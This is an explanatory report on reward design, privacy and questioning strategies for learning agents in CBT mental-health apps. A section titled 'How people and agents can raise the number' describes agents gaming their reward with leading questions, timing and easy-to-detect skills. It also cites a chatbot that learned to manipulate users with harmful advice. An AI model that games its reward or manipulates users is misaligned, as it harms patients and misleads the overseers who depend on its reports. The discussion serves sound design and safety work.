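In the basic version, the server sees each device's update, and the data behind an update can sometimes be recovered from it. Suppose a phone trains a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes or no, on a single day with 50 minutes of walking and 4 hours away from home. The model gives a 30 percent chance that the planned walk happened, and the walk did happen, so the error is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The phone's raw update contains this error for the model's constant term and the error times each feature for the other terms, which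 gives −35 for walking and −2.8 for time away from home. Anyone who sees the update can divide these two numbers by −0.7 to get back 50 minutes and 4 hours, and the error's minus sign shows that the walk happened.

Averaging over many days blurs this, but researchers have also reconstructed data in harder cases. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, attacks that combine several training rounds, and attacks that recover text from language models. It is less clear how often these attacks would work outside the laboratory. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a gap between demonstrations under controlled conditions and the risk in realistic systems. It also reports that Sweden's privacy authority reviewed one project and concluded that model weights from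 individual participants may contain sensitive information.

An attacker can do harm without reconstructing anyone's data. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a malicious server could tell whose data had helped train a model. The server was right 92 percent of the time across five activity datasets. If the model came from a depression app, knowing whose data had trained it would reveal who had been a patient.

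### An attack on mood data

In the most relevant test, *Exploring the Relationship Between Privacy and Utility in Mobile Health* (Shen, 2023) simulated federated training with data from 4,274 medical interns. The model predicted their daily mood ratings from Fitbit data, earlier ratings and basic facts such as age. The imagined attacker was an employee who could read every update that reached the server and knew the moods of a few interns. The attacker trained a second model to tell from a person's update whether their average mood was below the group's.

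The attack succeeded against federated learning alone. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect classification, exceeded 0.90 in the worst case. An attacker who knew the moods of only 10 interns could correctly classify a large majority of the others. People with the lowest moods were most at risk of exposure.

Shen then had each device limit the size of its update and add random noise before sending it. At the highest noise level, the attacker's AUC fell to about 0.59. The mood model explained about 10 percentage points less of the variation in mood, a relative loss of 17 percent, and took about 40 percent longer to train.

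The noise does not provide a strong privacy guarantee, although the trade-off looks good. Shen reports the amount of noise but no epsilon. By the standard formula for this kind of noise, a single update at the highest noise level has an epsilon above 30 (with a delta of one in 100,000), and training takes many updates. The noise stopped this attack, but a better one might still succeed. The simulation also filled in missing sensor data centrally, which a real federated system could not do, and 72 percent of days lacked at least one measurement.

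### What privacy costs in accuracy

Without added noise, federated training is often nearly as accurate as central training. Liu and colleagues used chest-sensor data from 15 people doing stressful, amusing or neutral tasks in a laboratory. The federated model was 92.8 percent accurate, compared with 93.2 percent for central training and 90.2 percent for separate models trained on each person. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Privacy-Preserving AI for Mental Wellbeing Monitoring*, Martis also found federated training competitive on several sets of passive sensing data, even when some devices dropped out.

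Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*, trained models on heart data from 74 people to tell positive from negative feelings. Federated and central training gave similar accuracy, but in the main test on new people the central model was right only 53 percent of the time, so matching its accuracy was no achievement.

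Some systems described as "federated" would not protect the woman's privacy. Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, trained a mood model on 167 students in six countries and treated each country as one participant. No data had to cross a border, but each country still pooled its students' records. The model's AUC was 0.744, and it did better than centrally trained models in five of the six countries. However, the central models could use only the features available in every country, while the federated one also used local features, so the comparison doesn't show that federation improved accuracy.

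Adding noise usually reduces accuracy more. *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection* (Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm, 2024) used wrist data from the same laboratory study as Liu and colleagues to compare an earlier private model with a new one trained on artificial data produced under differential privacy. *GraMFedDHAR* (Halder, Sen and Palit, 2025) trained a federated model to recognize seven physiotherapy exercises done by 30 people. *Federated Split Learning for Human Activity Recognition with Differential Privacy* (2024) tested another way of dividing the training between devices and a server.

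| Task | Privacy setting | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress or no stress, earlier model in Lange and colleagues | ε = 1 | 91.9% | 78.2% |
| The same, using artificial data | ε = 1 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Seven exercises, Halder and colleagues | Federated, ε = 1.5 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| The same | Federated, ε = 0.5 | 99.4% | 89.2% |
| Activity recognition, *Federated Split Learning for Human Activity Recognition with Differential Privacy* | Split between device and server, ε = 80 | Not directly comparable | About 12% lower |
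| The same | Split between device and server, ε = 50 | Not directly comparable | About 22% lower |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look. About 70 percent of the stress data came from periods without stress, so a model that always predicted "no stress" would score about 70 percent. Lange and colleagues also define differential privacy as protecting one data point rather than one person. Halder and colleagues tested their model on the same people it was trained on, and their seven supervised exercises are much easier to tell apart than a planned walk and an errand. *Differential Private Federated Transfer Learning for Mental Health Monitoring in Everyday Settings* (2024) reports that in everyday life, a federated stress detector with an epsilon of 1 was right 53 percent of the time, and only 40 percent of its stress alarms were correct.

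The epsilons can't be compared across studies either. An epsilon of 50 is an extremely weak limit, yet it came with a larger loss than an epsilon of 0.5 did for the exercises. The result depends on the model, the number of people, the number of training rounds and what the limit protects, so a developer has to measure the loss on the app's own task.

### Private analytics at Google's scale

Large companies already run such systems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains language models for its Android keyboard. In the older system, phones computed updates and sent them to the server, using secure aggregation to hide individual contributions. The new system does most of the computation on servers with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the company operating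 the machine.

Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for the programs that may process its data, then encrypts the data for use by those programs only. A key service releases the decryption key only to a program on the list. Both the service and the program run in sealed hardware. The program adds noise while training the model and releases only the protected results. Outsiders can read the program's code in the log. The keys expire, so the stored data should become unreadable after a set time.

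During 38 days of training a Japanese model, the older system used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. It favored phones that were often charging and on Wi-Fi, or were available at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. In a test of an English model with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one, and its privacy loss was one-third as large. Google measures privacy loss on a different scale from epsilon. With a delta of one in a million, the standard conversion gives an epsilon of about 3.7 for the new model and 6.6 for the old one, so the improvement is smaller when measured by epsilon.

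Raw data leave the phone in this design, but they are encrypted. Users have to trust the chip makers and rely on someone to check the public log. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that sealed hardware has known weaknesses. One is side channels, such as the timing of a computation, which can reveal information about the data inside. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) is devoted to that problem.

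Google has also used sealed hardware to study how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model inside the hardware turns text into structured summaries, and only noisy totals are released. A therapy app could use this method to count the kinds of coping skills in users' written answers without letting its staff read them. But the keyboard models were trained on data from millions of phones, and few therapy programs have more than a few thousand users.

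### Bandits that learn from private totals

To improve the Friday suggestion, the server sends every phone the current policy. Each phone uses it to decide whether to send the suggestion, then records whether a walk followed. The server later receives noisy totals for each option, updates the policy and sends it out again.

The totals have to account for how the policy chose between options. If it sends the suggestion to 90 percent of people who walked last week and 10 percent of those who didn't, the suggestion will seem to cause walks that regular walkers would have taken anyway. Keeping separate totals for the two groups would solve this. Alternatively, each phone can divide its result by the probability of the option it chose, so that a walk after an option with a 10 percent chance counts as 10. But one person can then change the total by 10 instead of 1, so the noise has to be ten times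 as large. Keeping every option's probability at 20 percent or more would limit this factor to five.

*Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections* (2025) describes the two main definitions of privacy used in research on private bandits. Under local differential privacy, each phone adds noise to its data before the learner sees it. Under joint differential privacy, the learner sees the real data but must limit what its actions reveal about that data. In the usual version of joint privacy, the woman's own messages can depend fully on her data, but messages to everyone else can barely depend on it. Joint privacy suits a therapy app better, because a message that didn't reflect her situation would be useless to her.

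In a third approach, an intermediary mixes the reports and removes the senders' identities before the learner receives them. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies this approach alongside the joint definition. Mixing lets each phone add less noise, but users have to trust the intermediary. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) argues that a standard learning method can be private and still perform as well as theory allows. These results describe performance as data accumulate, and tests of private bandits on therapy data are hard to find.

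For a small program, how often the policy updates may matter more than which algorithm it uses. Suppose a clinic has 200 users for 16 weeks, and each week a random half get the suggestion. The clinic wants a total epsilon of 1 for each person and adds noise only to the totals. If it updates the policy every week, each release gets an epsilon of 1/16. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 23 walks in a group of 100 people, enough to hide a true difference of 15 walks. If it waits until the end, each person can change the totals by up to 16, so the noise is again about 23 walks, but now out of 1,600 person-weeks for each option, which is an error of 1.4 percentage points.

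## Turning imperfect detections into a reward

The noise a developer adds for privacy has a known size and affects every message equally, so its effect on the totals is easy to calculate. A detector's mistakes are less predictable because they may depend on the phone, the skill or even the message the agent has just sent. If they depend on the message, the agent can learn to send the wrong one.

### How errors reach the agent

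Suppose the agent can send one of two messages on a Friday. Message A suggests texting a friend to set a time for the planned walk. Message B says that fresh air can lift a low mood. Across many users, message A actually leads to the walk 50 percent of the time and message B 40 percent. The phones detect walks with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, as in the earlier example.

Of every 100 people who receive message A, 50 take the walk. The phones detect 40 of them and wrongly mark 5 of the 50 who didn't go, for a total of 45. Of every 100 who receive message B, 40 take the walk. The phones detect 32 of them and wrongly mark 6 of the other 60, for a total of 38. A still looks better, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. If the phones' error rates are the same for both messages, the measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here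 is 0.70.

A smaller gap takes more messages to detect. A designer with perfect records would need to send each message about 385 times to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With this detector, the designer would need to send each message about 775 times. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the gap would be 2 points, and the designer would need to send each message almost 10,000 times.

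These errors only slow the agent's learning. Different error rates after the two messages are a bigger problem. People who read in message B that fresh air is good for them may go out to buy milk, and some phones will record that as the planned walk. If this raises the false-positive rate after B from 0.10 to 0.25, the phones wrongly record a walk for 15 of the 60 people who didn't take it, and B's total becomes 47.

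| | True practice | Detected, same errors for both | Detected, more false alarms after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Message B | 40% | 38% | 47% |

The agent would now learn to favor B. The 2-point difference is small, so it might send both messages about equally for a long time, but more data would only push it further toward the worse message. Every 100 people who got B instead of A would take 10 fewer walks.

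Practice that the detector misses can have the same effect. If A also encouraged people to leave their phones at home and enjoy the company, sensitivity after A would fall. If it fell below about 0.66, A would look worse than B even without the extra errands.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

If the designer knows the error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (detected rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

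where the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. For A, this gives (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50 percent. For B with the errands, it gives (0.47 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 40 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the correction for randomized response is a special case of it.

An agent can apply the formula to each result as it arrives. With a false-positive rate of 0.10, the reward is (1 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 1.29 for a detection and (0 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −0.14 for a period without one. These rewards average out to the true rate, but they don't show whether the woman went for her walk last Saturday. They also don't recover the lost information, because the formula scales up the noise as much as the gap, so the designer still needs about twice the data.

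The formula fails if the error rates are wrong for the message. If the designer had measured a false-positive rate of 0.10 before B existed and applied it to both messages, B's corrected rate would be 53 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 47. For rare skills, a small error in the false-positive rate can even make the corrected rate negative. Suppose 2 percent of people practice a skill and the false-positive rate is really 0.08, but the designer believes it is 0.10. The corrected rate is then about minus 1 percent. And as sensitivity approaches the false-positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

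The designer therefore has to measure errors separately for each message. One could ask a random sample of the people who received each message what they did, whether or not the phone marked a walk. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.25 from one of 0.10 takes about 100 people per message who didn't walk, which means roughly 200 answers for A and somewhat fewer for B. But some of those answers will also be wrong, and their error rates may differ between the messages too.

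The agent can rank the two messages without the formula when both have the same errors. It needs the formula to compare groups whose errors differ, such as people with old and new phones, or to estimate how much practice there really was.

### The chronic pain trial

The best test so far of a learning agent in CBT did not reward practice. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, 2016) describes the plan for this trial, in patients with chronic back pain at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All patients would have ten weeks of CBT by telephone. The comparison group would have a full-length session with a therapist every week. For the other group, an agent would choose each week between a full-length call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's progress. The agent was meant to save therapists'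 time without making any patient's results worse.

The agent learned from a daily automated call. Patients entered their pedometer step count, rated their skill practice from 0 to 10 and answered a question about how pain affected their functioning. In the protocol, the reward was the step count. The practice rating was part of the state, the information the agent uses to make its choices. The agent could learn, for example, that patients who practiced little walked more after a full-length call, but a higher practice rating did not itself increase the reward. An inflated rating could still cause errors about which patients needed help.

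Piette chose steps because they were an objective measure of physical function, a direct target of the treatment and an outcome that national guidelines recommended. The measure was not fully objective, because patients reported the pedometer's count themselves. The protocol left it to a post-trial analysis to determine whether combining steps with symptoms would work better.

The reward had changed by the time the trial ran. According to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022), the weekly score combined reported steps with how much pain interfered with the patient's life. It still did not include practice. Combining the two measures makes sense, because a patient could walk 8,000 steps in severe pain, or feel fine after a week of little activity. But the combined score also determines how many extra steps offset an increase in interference.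 If 1,000 steps counted as much as one point of interference, the agent would favor an option that added 1,100 steps even if it also added a point of interference. Someone has to decide whether a patient would agree to that trade-off.

Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, reported results for 278 patients. Their average age was 64, and 89 percent were men. The trial assigned 1.4 patients to the agent for each one in the comparison group, to give the agent more to learn from. The main outcome was disability from back pain, measured by a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Lower scores are better.

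| | Agent chose sessions | Full-length call every week |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | 0.72 points lower (95% CI: 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) | Reference |
| Disability at 6 months | 1.24 points lower (95% CI: 2.48 lower to 0) | Reference |
| Clear improvement in disability at 6 months | 37% | 19% |
| Clear improvement in pain intensity at 6 months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |

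The agent's patients did at least as well, with less than half the therapist time. Healio puts the figure at 30 percent, based on the mix of session types. The agent had the data it needed for 94 percent of its decisions.

It is less clear how much of this came from learning. The agent's patients also had a daily call about their steps, pain and practice, which may have helped by itself. A recorded message is also easier to complete than a 45-minute call. A third group with the same daily calls and a fixed schedule of shorter sessions would have separated these explanations. The trial does show that a designer can leave practice out of the reward, still use it to guide choices, and get good results. Because it tested only one reward, it doesn't show that steps and interference make a better reward than practice.

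The reward was probably safer because the agent could only choose between three kinds of session, which left it few ways to raise a step count except by helping people walk. Piette also planned for a panel of experts who could restrict the agent's choices. For example, if a patient's activity fell by more than 20 percent two weeks in a row, the panel could require the next two sessions to be full-length calls, whatever the agent had learned.

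### Rewarding what people say

Piette's group later built PowERED, a similar agent for people who had recently misused opioid painkillers. In *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, Piette (2023) describes 228 patients who received automated calls on up to five days a week for 12 weeks. Each week the agent chose between a short recorded message, a longer one and a live call with a counselor. The reward came entirely from patients' own reports, such as whether they had taken more pills than prescribed or used someone else's. These reports were converted to a risk score from 1 to 7, and anyone who reported taking no opioid pills that week got the best possible score.

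As the agent gained experience, the share of sessions in which it used live counselors fell from 34 percent to 16 percent. Reported risk also improved, and the estimated score in the group with the highest initial risk fell from 2.3 to 1.3. But everyone in the analysis had the agent, so changes in who enrolled or how they answered could have contributed. Piette acknowledges that some patients probably underreported, and the system had no record of medication use or overdoses to check their answers against. Patients answered only 51 percent of calls, compared with 88 percent in the pain trial.

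Even if everyone had been honest, the scores would also have varied too little to teach an agent much. Patients had the best possible score in 81 percent of the weeks with data. A yes/no record of practice would have the same weakness for someone who does her breathing exercises every day, or never does them, because the reward would rarely change.

PowerED did handle one detail well. People who reported no opioid use heard other questions instead, so that a "no" didn't shorten the call.

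LogMe based its reward on stated willingness, which is a step further removed from behavior. In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025) gave the app to 70 students in India for two weeks. Every hour from morning to early evening, it asked what they were doing and whom they were with, suggested a short task and asked, "Will you perform the given task at this moment?" Students could answer yes, no, or yes but not feasible right now. The tasks ranged from neck rolls and counting backward from 100 to calling a loved one. A Thompson sampling algorithm used the answers to learn which tasks to suggest.

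The researchers told students they didn't have to do the task, and didn't track whether they did. The average reward rose above the baseline of 0.5, and students were more willing when they were walking or eating. These results help in deciding when to make a suggestion, but they don't show whether anyone did the task, such as rolling their neck. This reward also favors suggestions that are easier to agree to, such as counting backward rather than calling your mother.

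The smoking study MARS came closer to practice itself. Over ten days, people trying to quit could receive prompts at six points a day, about two hours apart. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) describes the three options: no prompt, a prompt to use a low-effort strategy for self-control, or a prompt to use a higher-effort one. Researchers randomized the choice so that they could later work out which prompts get people to use such strategies.

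*Missing data in microrandomized trials* explains that the MARS app asked everyone two questions, about negative feelings and whether cigarettes were available, before it chose the prompt at random. If the questions themselves changed what people did, they did so in all three conditions.

| System | Signal | What it measures | How it could rise without more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowSalt4Life 2 | App opened within 30 minutes | Interest in the app | Curiosity about the notification |
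| LogMe | "Yes" to a suggested task | Willingness to do it | Easier suggestions |
| MARS | Engagement in a strategy | Short-term skill use | Exaggeration, if people report it themselves |
| Pain trial, as planned | Reported steps | Walking | Errands, or a rounded-up number |
| Pain trial, as run | Reported steps and interference from pain | Walking and daily functioning | The same, or a week with less pain |
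| PowerED | Reported opioid misuse | Risk, as patients describe it | Underreporting |

Gonzalez and colleagues warn that designers often confuse the reward with the behavior they care about. After LowSalt4Life 2, they plan to examine whether opening the app was a good enough stand-in for that behavior. Writing down the reward and the behavior separately before a trial makes this check possible.

### Practice, relief or recovery

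A designer could ignore whether people practice and reward the agent when they feel better. That seems closer to the goal of therapy, but the reward would depend heavily on when the app asks people how they feel.

*An Ecological Momentary Intervention Study of Emotional Responses to Smartphone-Prompted CBT Skills* (Bernstein, Bentley and colleagues, 2021) followed 25 adults for four weeks after a hospital stay for severe suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. As in Ball and colleagues' study, participants learned CBT skills in hospital and then received six phone prompts a day, half of which included an exercise. The app put the prompts in random order, and participants rated their feelings at every prompt and again after any exercise.

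People felt slightly less bad right after practicing, about four minutes after their first rating. They also felt less bad at the next prompt, about two hours later, when the previous prompt had included practice than when it had only asked about feelings. The second comparison is stronger evidence because the two kinds of prompt came in random order. The immediate improvement may have other causes, since strong feelings often fade within minutes anyway and someone who has just finished an exercise may feel she ought to be better.

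The researchers then compared each person's relief with their symptoms at the end of the study. They found no link between immediate relief and final symptoms, but greater relief at the later prompt was associated with milder symptoms. Only 19 people supplied final data, so a correlation had to exceed about .46 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a modest link with immediate relief. The link with later relief may also have arisen because people who were already recovering stayed calm for longer after each exercise.

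Rewarding immediate relief would still be risky. Bernstein and colleagues point out that noticing an emotion mindfully may bring people into closer contact with it, and so help less at first than later. Exposure is a clearer case. The man who is afraid of dogs feels worse as he walks up to one and better when he crosses the street to avoid it. An agent rewarded for his mood five minutes later would learn to help him avoid dogs.

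Mood two hours later is a better signal on this evidence, but much else happens in two hours.

Recovery is the ultimate goal, but it comes too late to be a good reward for week-to-week learning. In MARS, each person could have up to 60 decisions before a single final outcome. Wolf and colleagues argue that short-term responses may not capture long-term success, and developed a method to estimate which rule for sending prompts would give the best final outcome.

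Such estimates usually give more weight to people whose random prompts happened to match the rule researchers want to evaluate. Suppose a study tosses a coin to decide whether to send each prompt, and the new rule would make one of the two choices 60 percent of the time. Someone whose coin tosses matched the favored choice 36 times out of 60 would count about 130 times as much as someone with 24 matches. A few people can then determine the result. Wolf and colleagues steady the estimate by pulling the weights for early decisions toward 1, but this means they evaluate a slightly different rule.

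For a therapy app, confirmed practice is probably the best reward from week to week, because it comes soon after the message and relates directly to what the therapist taught. Symptoms and daily functioning are better checked over a longer period. If practice rises across hundreds of users for three months and nobody feels or functions better, the agent is encouraging the wrong practice, or users aren't really practicing.

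### How people and agents can raise the number

Some people will say they practiced when they didn't because they don't want to disappoint the agent, even though they know it is software. Others will do so because they have noticed that "yes" brings a cheerful reply and "no" brings another suggestion. Praise is a normal part of therapy, and the protocol for the pain trial called for therapists to praise any skill practice. But if an agent praises every "yes", people also learn to say "yes" whether or not they practiced.

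The agent can then learn to make use of this, without anyone programming it to cheat.

Suppose the agent can word the evening question plainly, as "Did you do any paced breathing today?", or in a leading way, as "I bet you managed your breathing today, didn't you?" With either wording, 30 percent of people practice, and all of them say yes. Among the rest, 10 percent say yes to the plain question and 30 percent to the leading one. The reported rate is therefore 37 percent with the plain question and 51 percent with the leading one, so the agent would wrongly rate the leading question as highly effective.

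The agent can inflate its reward just as well through timing. In the earlier example of missing answers, a woman practiced on 50 percent of easy days and 20 percent of hard ones. If the reward is the share of "yes" answers and the agent decides when to ask, it can raise that share from 35 to 50 percent by asking only on easy days. It could also send a breathing reminder at ten in the evening to someone who always does her breathing at bedtime. Practice would follow nearly every time, but it would have happened without the reminder.

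The reward also favors skills that are easy to detect. Suppose people check a thought 40 percent of the time when the app suggests it, but the app detects only 30 percent of those occasions because the person has to answer a question. They do paced breathing 25 percent of the time when it is suggested, and a watch detects 80 percent of the sessions. Ignoring false alarms, the agent receives 12 rewards per 100 suggestions to check a thought and 20 per 100 suggestions to breathe. It will drop thought checking, even though people were more willing to practice it. And if one minute of breathing earns the same reward as an hour in the park with Jo, the agent will suggest one-minute breathing often.

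These worries are realistic, judging by the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where a chatbot learned to target only the users who would reward harmful advice. Such targeting is hard to spot because, if 2 percent of an app's users were open to that kind of influence, a reviewer who read conversations with 50 random users would expect to find only one of them. The chatbot was rewarded for approval from simulated users, not for real users' reports of practice. But users also make those reports to the agent, so it can influence them in the same way.

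### Keeping the reward honest

The most useful protection is to have a separate part of the app ask about practice, with fixed wording and at times chosen by the designer or at random. The app should reply the same way to "yes" and "no". The agent can then change what people do without being able to change the question. It can still influence what people count as practice by what it says earlier in the day ("that deep breath at the traffic light counts, you know"), so someone should regularly read conversations from people whose reported practice has risen sharply.

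The therapist should decide which skills a person works on, and the agent should choose only how to support that practice. This removes most of the agent's incentive to favor skills that are easy to detect. A daily limit on credit for each skill would stop the agent from earning more and more credit from one-minute breathing sessions. The agent should also send nothing on some randomly chosen occasions, and earn credit only for practice beyond what happens on those occasions. The bedtime reminder would then earn almost nothing, because the person would usually practice without it.

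Some problems will get past all of this, but most leave traces in data that the app already has.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reported practice rises, but detected walks don't | People are reporting more, not practicing more | Check a random sample and review what the agent says before the question |
| False alarms are more common after one message | The message leads to errands or similar behavior | Use that message's own error rates, or withdraw it |
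| Many breathing sessions last just over a minute | The agent suggests the shortest session that counts | Lower the daily limit or change the rule |
| One skill crowds out the others | It is easier to detect | Return to the therapist's plan |
| Practice rises for months, but symptoms don't improve | The practice isn't real or isn't helping | Stop the agent from learning until someone has found out why |

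If the designer responds to these signs by no longer counting sessions of 60 to 70 seconds, the agent may move on to sessions of 71 seconds. It is better to ask why short sessions became so common and whether the people doing them feel any calmer.

A designer can also randomly assign some users to a fixed schedule of messages. If the agent's users report more practice than that group but recover no better, the reward is probably at fault. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the pain trial, where 37 percent of one group and 19 percent of the other clearly improved, would take about 95 people per group. Detecting a difference between 30 and 25 percent would take about 1,250 per group, so a single clinic could run its agent for years without finding out whether it helps.

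## Deciding when to ask and when to rely on sensors

The woman's answer can correct a detector's mistake, but every question adds to her burden. It makes sense to ask only when the answer is useful enough to justify that burden.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that on Sunday the agent chooses next week's plan. It can repeat the walk with Jo or simplify it to a short walk near home. If the woman went on Saturday, repeating the plan has a value of 1 and simplifying it has a value of 0.4, because the easier plan would hold her back. If she didn't go, repeating it has a value of 0 and simplifying it has a value of 0.6. The agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she went.

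| | She went (60%) | She didn't go (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the plan | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Simplify the plan | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Ask, then choose | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

Without asking, the agent should repeat the plan, which has an expected value of 0.60. A truthful answer raises that to 0.84, so asking is worth up to 0.24. If a sensor makes it 95 percent likely that she went, repeating the plan already has an expected value of 0.95, and a truthful answer raises that only to 0.98, a gain of 0.03.

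Asking is worth the most, 0.30, when there is a 50 percent chance that she went and the two plans look equally good. It is worth little when the agent is nearly sure either way. For example, if a sensor reading makes the agent 95 percent sure that she stayed at home, asking is again worth only 0.03.

Missing and false answers reduce these figures. If she answers 72 percent of prompts, the average in Drexl and colleagues' synthesis, the 0.24 falls to about 0.17. If she always answers but has a 10 percent chance of saying "yes" when she didn't go, the 0.24 falls to about 0.22.

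The burden of asking is harder to estimate. *Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs* (2025) cites research in which people found shorter surveys less burdensome, but findings on the number of prompts are mixed. It also describes a method that prompted people more often but asked fewer questions each time. Its response rates stayed stable over four weeks, while those for traditional surveys declined. A single tap may therefore add little burden. A designer might start by setting the burden of one question at 0.10, which treats ten questions as being as bad as losing the full value of one week's plan. At that setting, the app should ask only when the chance that she went is between about 17 and 83 percent.

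### Asking after the phone has checked

The phone's check of the planned walk changes those chances. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and a woman who keeps 60 percent of her plans, as in the earlier example, the three possible labels lead to different decisions:

| Phone's label | Chance that she went | Best plan without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 92% | Repeat | 0.05 |
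| Not confirmed | 25% | Simplify | 0.15 |
| No usable data | 60% | Repeat | 0.24 |

If each question carries a burden of 0.10, the app should ask unless the phone has confirmed the walk. If the phone always has usable data, the app would ask on about half of Saturdays. The phone's check alone raises the expected value of next week's plan from 0.60 to 0.74, and adding these questions raises it to 0.82. Asking every Saturday would raise it only to 0.84, before subtracting the burden of the extra questions.

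These figures cover only the next decision. The agent can also learn from an answer how well its messages work, which could improve many later decisions.

### Paying to see a reward

In most reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward after every action. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has a fixed amount deducted from its total each time it chooses to see a reward. Unseen rewards still count, so the agent tries to maximize the sum of all its rewards minus the deductions.

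If the average reward of each option never changes, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a question reaches the next decision with the same information and less time left to use it, so if asking wasn't worthwhile before, it won't be now.

It is hard for an agent to know when to stop asking. Suppose that a person walked three of the five times the agent sent the Friday suggestion, and one of the five times it sent nothing. One more answer can't change which option has led to walks more often, so an agent that considers only the next answer will see no value in it and stop asking. But 20 more answers might show that the suggestion doesn't help.

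Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many consecutive answers it would take to change which option the agent favors. The agent keeps asking as long as the total penalty for requesting those answers is below a set multiple of the expected loss from settling on its current favorite. In simulations lasting 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across small and large penalties.

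Krueger and colleagues also point out that some rewards are never worth observing. Every chess game starts from the same position, so knowing how good that position is can't improve a player's choices. Likewise, if the therapist has assigned the same breathing exercise for a month and the agent sends the same reminder every day, the answers can't improve the agent's choices, though the therapist may still want them.

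### Rewards that nobody sees

Sometimes the agent can't observe a reward whatever it does, for example because the woman's phone is dead and she ignores the question. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by adding a monitor to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action produces a reward and leads to a new state. The monitor is a separate process that determines whether the agent observes the reward. It has its own states and actions, and using it can carry a penalty.

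Their example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If it spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the floor is still wet. The robot should not learn that spilling water is harmless, or that avoiding the owner is a good way to prevent complaints. For the woman's agent, the monitor's state would include whether her phone is charged and with her, and asking a question would be a monitor action. A walk without her phone still counts as practice, even though the agent receives no reward for it.

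*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards that the agent can never see. Many learning methods direct the agent toward unfamiliar options in case they turn out to be good. If trying an option never reveals its reward, the agent may keep trying it forever. The paper's algorithm first observes every reward it can, then assumes the rest are as low as they could be. It learned faster than an earlier method in about four dozen test environments.

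Assuming the worst would be a mistake for the skill of checking thoughts, which no sensor can detect. If the woman never answered questions about it, the agent would treat the skill as worthless and stop supporting it, even though her therapist chose it. The assumption makes more sense for a new type of message, because the agent should be slow to send a message to everyone if it can't find out whether the message helps.

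An agent can also make the opposite mistake of relying too broadly on what it has observed. For example, an agent that has learned which messages work for people who answer questions may wrongly assume that the same messages work for people who don't. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls this kind of mistake overgeneralization and proposes that agents act cautiously when they can't observe rewards.

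This research also assumes more accurate feedback than a therapy app can get. In Kazemipour and colleagues' model, the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. In a therapy app, the phone can record a walk that never happened, and the woman can report one she didn't take.

### When a question does harm later

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the situation closest to the woman's. Gao, Xu and colleagues applied their method to HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The agent aims to raise the user's commitment to being active, which it can't observe directly.

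The agent makes two decisions each day. It first decides whether to send a survey about the user's commitment the day before. It then decides whether to send a walking suggestion, using the survey answer if it asked for one. Too many surveys or suggestions reduce the user's engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective. The agent receives no immediate penalty for asking, so it has to learn about this harm from what happens on later days.

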